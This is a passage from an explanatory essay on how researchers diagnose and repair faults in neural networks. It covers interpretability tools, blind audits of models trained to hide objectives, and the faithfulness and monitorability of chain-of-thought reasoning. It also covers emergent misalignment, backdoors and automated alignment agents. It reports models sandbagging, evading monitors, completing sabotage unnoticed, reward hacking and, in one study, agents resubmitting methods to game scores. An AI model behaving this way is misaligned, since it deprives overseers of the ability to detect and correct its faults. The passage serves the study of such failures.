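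*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more hopeful view, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a common score for comparing explanation methods on this task. Even so, heat maps seem best suited to following up a suspicion. Someone who already suspects the marker can test it more directly by pasting it onto other X-rays and seeing whether the diagnosis changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the COVID-19 networks.

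### Tracing a failure to training examples

A second approach looks for the cause in the training data. An influence function takes a trained network, its training examples and one output, and estimates how the loss on that output would change if the developer removed a given example and trained the network again. Retraining once per example would be far too expensive, so the method uses calculus instead:

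$$I(z,z') = \nabla \ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

Here $z$ is the training example and $z'$ is the output under investigation. Each gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives how fast a loss changes as each weight changes. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the score is high, training on $z$ moved the weights in a direction that made $z'$ more likely.

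For example, suppose a model with one weight learns the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error. The average is 10, and one of the numbers is 60. The gradient for that number is $10-60=-50$, and $H$ is 1. The method predicts that removing it would shift the average by $-50/100$, to 9.5. The actual average without it is 9.495.

The formula is much harder to apply to large networks, because $H$ has a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reached models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating $H$. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million weights. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train for that long. Removing one example also often fails to reveal the cause of an error. If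 a hundred web pages repeat the same false claim, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they may be the cause.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They then selected the cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Apart from chance variation in training, the removed sentences must have made the difference in those cases, so a good tracing method should rank those sentences near the top.

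Success varied widely. With the largest collection, 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the best method's top ten sentences were relevant for one pattern ("there are few cars", not "there are all cars"). For reflexives ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself"), at most 30% were relevant, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, at most 35% were relevant, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

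Some of the other sentences in the top ten were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

These rankings used the difference between a sentence's influence on the right answer and its influence on a wrong one. That is a fair test of diagnosis, because someone investigating a known failure usually has both answers. But there may be no small set of examples responsible for the failure. Of the facts that Wikipedia supported well enough to be learnable, the full model knew 20.5%, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still knew 17.3%. Models apparently pick up many facts from scattered hints or infer them from general patterns, and they may pick up errors in the same way. Even a correct list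 of the responsible examples might not help if they look harmless, like the lists of numbers that made some student models name the teacher's favourite animal.

### Features inside the network

Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers start with activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the network processes an input. Activations are hard to read directly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

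A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate them. It takes a list of activations $h$ and turns it into a much longer list $a$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Then it rebuilds the original list from the few entries that are not:

$$a = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, a + b_d.$$

One common version trains the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

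The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of $a$ is a "feature". A researcher or another language model labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. If these are all about tax law, the feature is labelled "tax law". For any new input, the method then returns a short list of labelled features.

No one has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the features against, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The test included harmful requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the training examples. It also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

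The competing method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes also did worse on the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ than on the originals, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding information that mattered. The team decided to make research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

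That result counts against the features as a practical tool, but it does not test whether they can reveal something nobody has thought of, which is what an investigator most needs. A probe can find harmful intent only because someone has thought of it and labelled examples. In this project, the features did reveal something nobody had thought of. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and the features revealed small differences in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. A probe could have used these differences as shortcuts, so the team removed them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) spotted such flaws about as well with simpler methods.

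Later evidence also casts doubt on the idea that features are a network's real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the leader of the DeepMind team described the team's move away from complete reverse-engineering towards narrower aims that researchers can test on today's models.

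### Circuits and unspoken words

Circuit tracing links features into a chain of causes for one answer. Researchers used it to find Claude 3.5 Haiku's two parallel routes to 36 + 59. They train features that can stand in for parts of the network's calculation, then run a prompt and note which ones are active. For that prompt, they treat the links between features as fixed, so feature $i$ contributes $a_i v_{ij}$ to a later feature $j$, where $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $v_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. They keep the largest contributions and draw them as a diagram leading from the prompt to the answer. They then suppress a feature in the original network and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

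The last step makes this stronger evidence than a heat map because it tests a proposed cause by intervening on it. But each diagram covers only one prompt and omits anything the features fail to capture. Smith and colleagues expect such extensions of sparse autoencoders to have the same weaknesses as the autoencoders themselves.

A newer method does without learned features. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes the activations at one layer and one position in a text and returns a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model say, now or later. To build the lens for layer $l$, the researchers calculated

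$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change in the activations at position $t$ on the final layer's activations at the same or a later position $t'$. They averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts, so that the result would reflect what the activations generally lead to, not what they do in one context. Multiplying a new set of activations by $J_l$ gives an estimate of the final layer's activations, and the model's own last step turns these into scores for words.

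The words can be informative even when the model never writes them. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens. In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared, and removing the corresponding activations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens returned "secretly" and "trick". This last result is encouraging, but it was not a blind test, because the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do.

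According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the activations the lens can read play no part in most of what a model does, including fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts. A fault in that automatic processing might never show up as a word in the lens's output. The prejudice against African American English could be such a fault, though that is a guess. The basic version of the lens can also find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Outsiders can at least try the lens, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

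### Blind audits

A fairer test is to hide a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 study also contributed two techniques that later auditors have used. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Either may reveal something the model has learned to hide only when it answers as an assistant.

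Success by three out of four teams is impressive, but the exercise tested only one model, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer. In another game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only give models inputs and read the outputs could not identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Meta's Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent, based on Claude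 Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length, then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
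| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the more effective training against confession. On these models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

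More information sometimes made the agent perform worse. A model pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In other cases the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

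These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Ten guesses is generous, but a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more faults. Faults that researchers add through brief training may also be easier to find than those that develop during the main training. The comparison between kinds of model is more informative, because a tool that works well on one kind can be useless on another. Nobody knows which kind a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

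### Asking the model

An investigator can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and reasoning models look especially promising for this because they write out their working. But the written steps need to be faithful, meaning that they are the steps that actually produced the answer. Claude's explanation that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59 was unfaithful, because it had not computed the sum that way.

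Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B because of the cue, a faithful explanation would mention it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for the company's non-reasoning model. An investigator who relied on R1's written reasoning would still have missed the cause in about two in five cases.

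The omissions also follow a pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The review also covers another test in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't depending on those steps.

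Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justifies it differently each time. Reasoning models again did better than others, though not perfectly.

A model's written reasoning may be useful for safety even if it isn't completely faithful, as long as a reader can detect misbehaviour in it. Researchers call this monitorability, and it recently declined in a leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in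 tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The more detailed system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide its reasoning, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. The tests show that Astra can hide its reasoning, but they don't show that it usually does. Still, a written explanation is weaker evidence when the model can leave out the incriminating part, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that some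 outside experts fear the model's design will make the problem worse in later agents.

### Models that people can read

All of these methods try to explain a network after training. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Where the stakes are high, she thinks developers should build models that people can understand in the first place. One argument in her favour is that an explanation simpler than the network must disagree with it on some inputs, because otherwise the explanation could replace the network. Whoever relies on the explanation can't easily tell which inputs those are.

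*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions probably never require an opaque model. The pneumonia study, in which the readable model lost no accuracy, supports this position. The paper also criticizes most developers for never trying to build a readable model.

The usual reply is that this works for tables of data but not for images or language. Each of the 46 features in the pneumonia records meant something to a doctor, so a curve for each was informative. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing. No readable model comes close to the leading networks at writing text or solving research problems in mathematics. A developer could have a network measure things that doctors have names for, such as the size of a shadow on the lung, and combine the measurements with a readable rule. People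 could then inspect the rule, but the network might still be measuring the hospital's marker instead of the shadow.

Rudin's argument therefore seems right as a first step. Before using a network for a high-stakes decision based on a table of meaningful measurements, a developer should build a readable model and check whether it is any less accurate than the network. The argument is much less helpful for networks that process camera images or run chatbots.

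### Finding one cause and ruling out others

Investigators can often find a cause, particularly when they start from a specific failure and can intervene to test their suspicion. Once a hospital knows that a network reads the marker, it can repeat the marker-swapping test on every later version.

Finding one fault in a network does little to show that no others remain. The three teams that found the planted objective had no way to show that the model lacked a second one. The same kind of doubt led the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s to reject their networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient inspection can find certain deliberately planted faults.

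Even for faults that auditors can find, a clean audit is only modest evidence that a model is free of them. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. The audit misses 42 faulty models, so 42 of the 942 models that pass, or 4.5%, still have the fault. At the 22% success rate for the hardest models, 8% of the models that pass have the fault, only slightly below the 10% rate before the audit. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which success rate applies, because researchers can measure these rates only for faults they planted themselves.

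## Can a fault be corrected without causing new ones?

The other half of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's third risk is correcting a network once investigators know why it failed. In the written shutdown program, an engineer changes 2,835 back to 2,385, and anyone reading that line can see that the change affects only the pressures between those two numbers. A network has no such line to edit, so developers have to adjust its weights, which also help to produce all its other answers.

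Suppose a developer takes one training step to correct the network's answer on an example $z$. The step moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step and $\nabla\ell(z)$ gives how fast the loss on $z$ changes with each weight. The loss on any other example $z'$ then changes by about

$$-\eta\;\nabla\ell(z')\cdot\nabla\ell(z).$$

The correction also improves the answer to $z'$ if the two gradients point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they point in opposing directions. A developer can calculate this for known examples but not for inputs that nobody has collected. In an extreme case from 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then to add 2, and found that it soon got the first set of sums wrong. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but mainly protects the behaviour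 those examples cover.

### Better data

The most direct repair is to remove the cause from the data and train again. This worked for the welfare-benefit networks, and correcting the label removed most of the bias in the health-cost software. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) measured how much the mix of examples matters in Waterbirds, the image set in which birds usually appear against a matching background. With the same training method each time, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4% when all the training backgrounds matched, 73.8% when 95% matched, and 91.9% when half matched.

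Balanced data of this kind are often hard to get. For example, a hospital can't readily collect more data on the kinds of pneumonia patients it rarely sees. Retraining from scratch also produces a new network, which may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the repair.

### Training for the worst-off group

If the rare examples exist but are few, a developer can make them count for more. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

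$$\min_w\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The fraction and sum give the average loss over the $n_g$ examples in group $g$. The maximum is the highest of these group averages, and training adjusts the weights $w$ to lower it. A group of 56 images can therefore influence training as much as a group of 3,500.

In the two-hospital example, ordinary training selected the network that used both the marker and the shadow on the lungs. But on patients whose marker is misleading, that network has a loss of 1.40, compared with 0.42 for the shadow-only network, so group DRO selects the shadow-only network.

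Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among groups, did not work reliably by itself on large networks. Such networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Stopping group DRO early, before the network could memorise the rare examples, raised its worst-group accuracy to 88.3%. Its average accuracy was then 91.8%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training.

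Small groups remained a weakness. With another method of preventing memorisation, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was still 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The smallest group has only 56 training images, and giving them extra weight does not make them as varied as the few thousand in the largest group.

### Retraining only the last layer

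Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the right feature too. The network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it could recognise the birds. But its last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features, gave too much weight to the background.

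They therefore kept all the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes on one graphics processor. The table compares this method with ordinary training and group DRO on four tasks, giving worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
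| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9% / 98.1% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences agree | 65.9% / 82.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell in every case, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. This is expected, because a shortcut helps on the usual mix of examples. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much harm errors in the worst group would do.

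The method can't recover a feature the network never learned. It recovered the true feature poorly in an artificial test where a simple shortcut always gave the right answer and the true feature was a much harder image. Both repairs also require someone to know what the shortcut is and label a set of examples by group.

### Suppressing one shortcut and exposing another

Real images usually contain several possible shortcuts. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023) built UrbanCars, the set of city and country cars described earlier. In training, the background and the added object each match the car 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when the background, the object or both were misleading.

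| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Loss, misleading background | Loss, misleading object | Loss, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New last layer, background labels only | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |

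Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a misleading background. A developer who tested only the shortcut they were correcting would have seen the improvement but missed the increased loss from the other shortcut.

Li and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that it can happen even if the network gives that shortcut no more weight than before. In a simple linear model, each feature that is right with probability $q$ adds $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ to the score for the answer it favours. The lung shadow, right for 85% of patients, adds 1.7, and the hospital marker, right for 90%, adds 2.2. Suppose the network also uses the model of scanner, which is right for 75% and adds 1.1. For a patient whose marker alone is misleading, the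 total for the correct diagnosis is

$$1.7 + 1.1 - 2.2 = 0.6,$$

so the network gets it right. If a developer then removes the scanner shortcut, the total falls to −0.5 and the network gets it wrong. The scanner had been cancelling out part of the marker's influence by luck.

Removing the marker instead would have left a total of at least $1.7-1.1=0.6$ for every patient whose shadow was not misleading, so it is better to remove the strongest shortcut first. Alavi also proves that, in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as a developer removes more shortcuts. The table is consistent with this, since every repair reduced the loss when both features were misleading.

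Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut and combines their answers. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix. It doesn't need labels for each image, but the developer must know which shortcuts exist. Alavi's newer method uses the network's mistakes to identify possible shortcuts, then retrains the network on images edited to break the connection between the shortcut and the correct answer, such as by changing the background. It beat the methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars when the edits were exact. With AI-generated edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six tests, but by less than with exact edits.

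Faulty edits can do serious damage. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single edit among 1,000 training examples changed the true feature but kept the old label. Once the model had fitted that example, its worst-group accuracy was zero. The simulation used unusually clean data, and penalising large weights reduced the danger, but the result is still a good reason to have people check a sample of the edits.

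### Editing one fact in a language model

A language model may need a much smaller correction, such as the name of a new prime minister. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that treats one weight matrix $W$ in the middle of the model as a look-up table. The activations for a subject, say the Eiffel Tower, form a "key" $k^*$, and $Wk^*$ is the value the table returns. ROME makes the smallest suitable change to $W$ so that the key returns a new value $v^*$, one that makes the model place the tower in Rome, for example. For any other key $k$, the new matrix $W'$ gives

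$$W'k = Wk + r(k)\,(v^*-Wk^*),\qquad r(k)=\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

$C$ is a matrix that describes the keys found in ordinary text. For the Eiffel Tower, $r$ is 1, so the correction applies in full. For other subjects, a fraction of it applies, and that fraction is zero only if their keys are unrelated to $k^*$ in this sense. One edit may hardly affect them, but the fractions can add up over many edits.

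In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that the main editing methods often failed to update related facts, such as which country the tower is now in. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2024, Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that even a single edit could sometimes ruin a model's general performance. In 2025, Yang's group tested edits on questions that models had answered wrongly. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier research, partly because earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words as it wrote each answer. The methods failed badly after 1,000 successive edits.

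Newer methods such as AlphaEdit, from Junfeng Fang and colleagues, limit an edit to directions that leave a sample of old keys unchanged. This should reduce damage to facts similar to those in the sample. For facts that change often, it seems safer to keep them in a database and put them in the prompt, because someone can correct an entry without changing the weights.

### A narrow change with broad effects

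Fine-tuning can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers to 20% of the questions the researchers selected on other subjects, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%.

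In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, not on the code itself. They call it emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour contrary to what people want from the model.

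The researchers chose questions likely to reveal a problem, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often users would encounter one. The training data were also deliberately bad, and the secure-code result shows that narrow fine-tuning is not always dangerous. Two other results are more worrying for someone planning a repair, because they show that a retest with ordinary questions could miss a problem. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for answers in a format like that of the training data, and other models misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the request.

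*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests this happens because bad examples strengthen internal features representing a "toxic persona", which the model can then express on any subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models. Strengthening single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting such features returned misaligned models almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

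*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such accounts depend on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal workings. The objection has some force, since researchers choose which features to examine and what to call them. But changing a feature and seeing the behaviour change is still good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, though this evidence doesn't explain why insecure code strengthens that feature. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that result holds up, it could help testers choose which questions to check.

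The 2025 persona study found that further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the effect in experiments, even when the data had nothing to do with safety. Removing suspicious material from training data is less dependable. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, student models picked up a teacher model's favourite animal from lists of numbers. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed 666, 911 and other numbers with bad associations.

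### Repairs found by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most hopeful evidence. In the study, teams of AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten known failures in small open models, including deception, invented claims, social bias and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and used the score to plan the next attempt. They continued this way for up to 48 hours.

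Each score measured the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

A rise from 60% to 94%, for example, closes 85% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests of the same failure. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so the agents could not easily succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the rest.

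For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in longer simulated conversations they reduced the target behaviour in almost every comparison. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score.

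Chen and colleagues checked for side effects on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if its score on one of these was clearly lower than before, so methods that caused small losses could pass. They did not measure other abilities, or whether the repairs would survive extensive further training. In the main experiments, a method could also pass even if it made some of the other nine failures worse.

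Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one failure can worsen another. In a separate experiment, they therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. The best method used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a combined audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a good result for so little data, but it applies only to failures that the audit measures.

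The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns more broadly that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The ten failures the agents worked on were relatively safe choices because good tests for them already existed, whereas an unfamiliar fault has no score for an agent to improve.

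### How much to test again

After any of these repairs, the old test results describe a network that is no longer in use. A better overall score doesn't show that the repair caused no new errors. If accuracy on 10,000 cases rises from 95% to 96%, the repair may have corrected 100 errors and caused none, or corrected 300 and caused 200.

Developers don't always have to repeat every test, though. If the new network gives a wrong answer, either the old one gave the same wrong answer or the two networks differ. So

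$$\Pr[\text{new wrong}] \le \Pr[\text{old wrong}] + \Pr[\text{answers differ and new wrong}].$$

Suppose earlier tests showed, with 95% confidence, that the old network's error rate was below one in 10,000. The developer runs both networks on 30,000 fresh inputs, and they differ on 60, so experts need to check only those 60. If the new network is right on all of them, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the networks differ and the new one is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs. Adding the two bounds puts the new network's error rate below two in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence.

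This method saves a lot of labelling, but the allowance grows with every update, so the developer eventually has to run the full tests again. It also assumes that the test inputs match those the network receives in use. Rare emergencies need their own tests, as does any shortcut the network is known to have learned, and a formal proof about the old weights has to be checked against the new ones. The method is of little use for a chatbot, because an update may change the wording of nearly every answer.

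Makers of medical software have to consider whether each update will cause new faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

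The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software, issued in December 2024, recommends three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker expects to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release the update, and what results the retrained network must achieve. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and addresses the problem Li and colleagues found by considering how the changes might affect one another.

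For pneumonia software, a plan might allow retraining on X-rays from new scanners if the network still catches 95% of cases at every hospital in the test and its answers don't change when the markers are swapped. The maker has to choose those conditions before seeing the new results, which makes a poor result harder to excuse. But a plan can cover only changes that someone foresaw, so a repair for an unexpected fault may still need a new submission. Weak tests can also miss a fault. If the plan required only high accuracy at hospitals A and B, a retrained network that still relied on the marker would pass.

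## What role may neural networks play in nuclear power plants?

Developers usually can't show that a neural network will work in every case, however carefully they test or repair it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee named nuclear power plants as a place where this matters, yet plants have begun to use AI. They can do so because a component that nobody fully trusts may still be useful if simpler equipment limits the harm it can do. In a nuclear plant, the most important such equipment is the system that shuts the reactor down.

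### How a reactor protection system earns trust

The two-out-of-four pressure rule described earlier belongs to such a system. Each transmitter has its own channel, which votes for or against a shutdown. The voting logic has only $2^4 = 16$ possible inputs, so an engineer can try them all and confirm that the 11 with at least two votes cause a shutdown and the other five don't. A shutdown cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the neutron-absorbing control rods, so the rods fall into the core. A loss of power would also release them.

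Voting protects against two opposite errors. Suppose each channel misses a real high pressure on one occasion in 100, independently of the others. The system then fails to act only if at least three of the four channels miss it, which has a probability of

$$4(0.01)^3(0.99) + (0.01)^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

If each channel also gives a false alarm on one check in 100, two or more will do so together on about six checks in 10,000. Requiring only one vote would cause false shutdowns on 3.9% of checks, while requiring all four would cause the system to miss 3.9% of real emergencies.

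These figures assume that the channels fail independently. A shared fault that disabled all four channels on one occasion in 10,000 would be 25 times as likely as the independent failures. Four copies of the same network, given the same readings, would make the same mistakes, so voting among them would add no protection.

Engineers also keep the protection system separate from the control system, which holds the pressure near its target in normal operation. If the control system takes its reading from one of the four transmitters and that transmitter sticks at a low value, the control system turns on heaters and raises the real pressure. The protection channel that uses the same transmitter can't detect the rise. A shutdown requires two votes, so if a second transmitter also fails, the remaining two can still trigger it. With only three transmitters, just one would be left.

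### The regulators' paper of 2024

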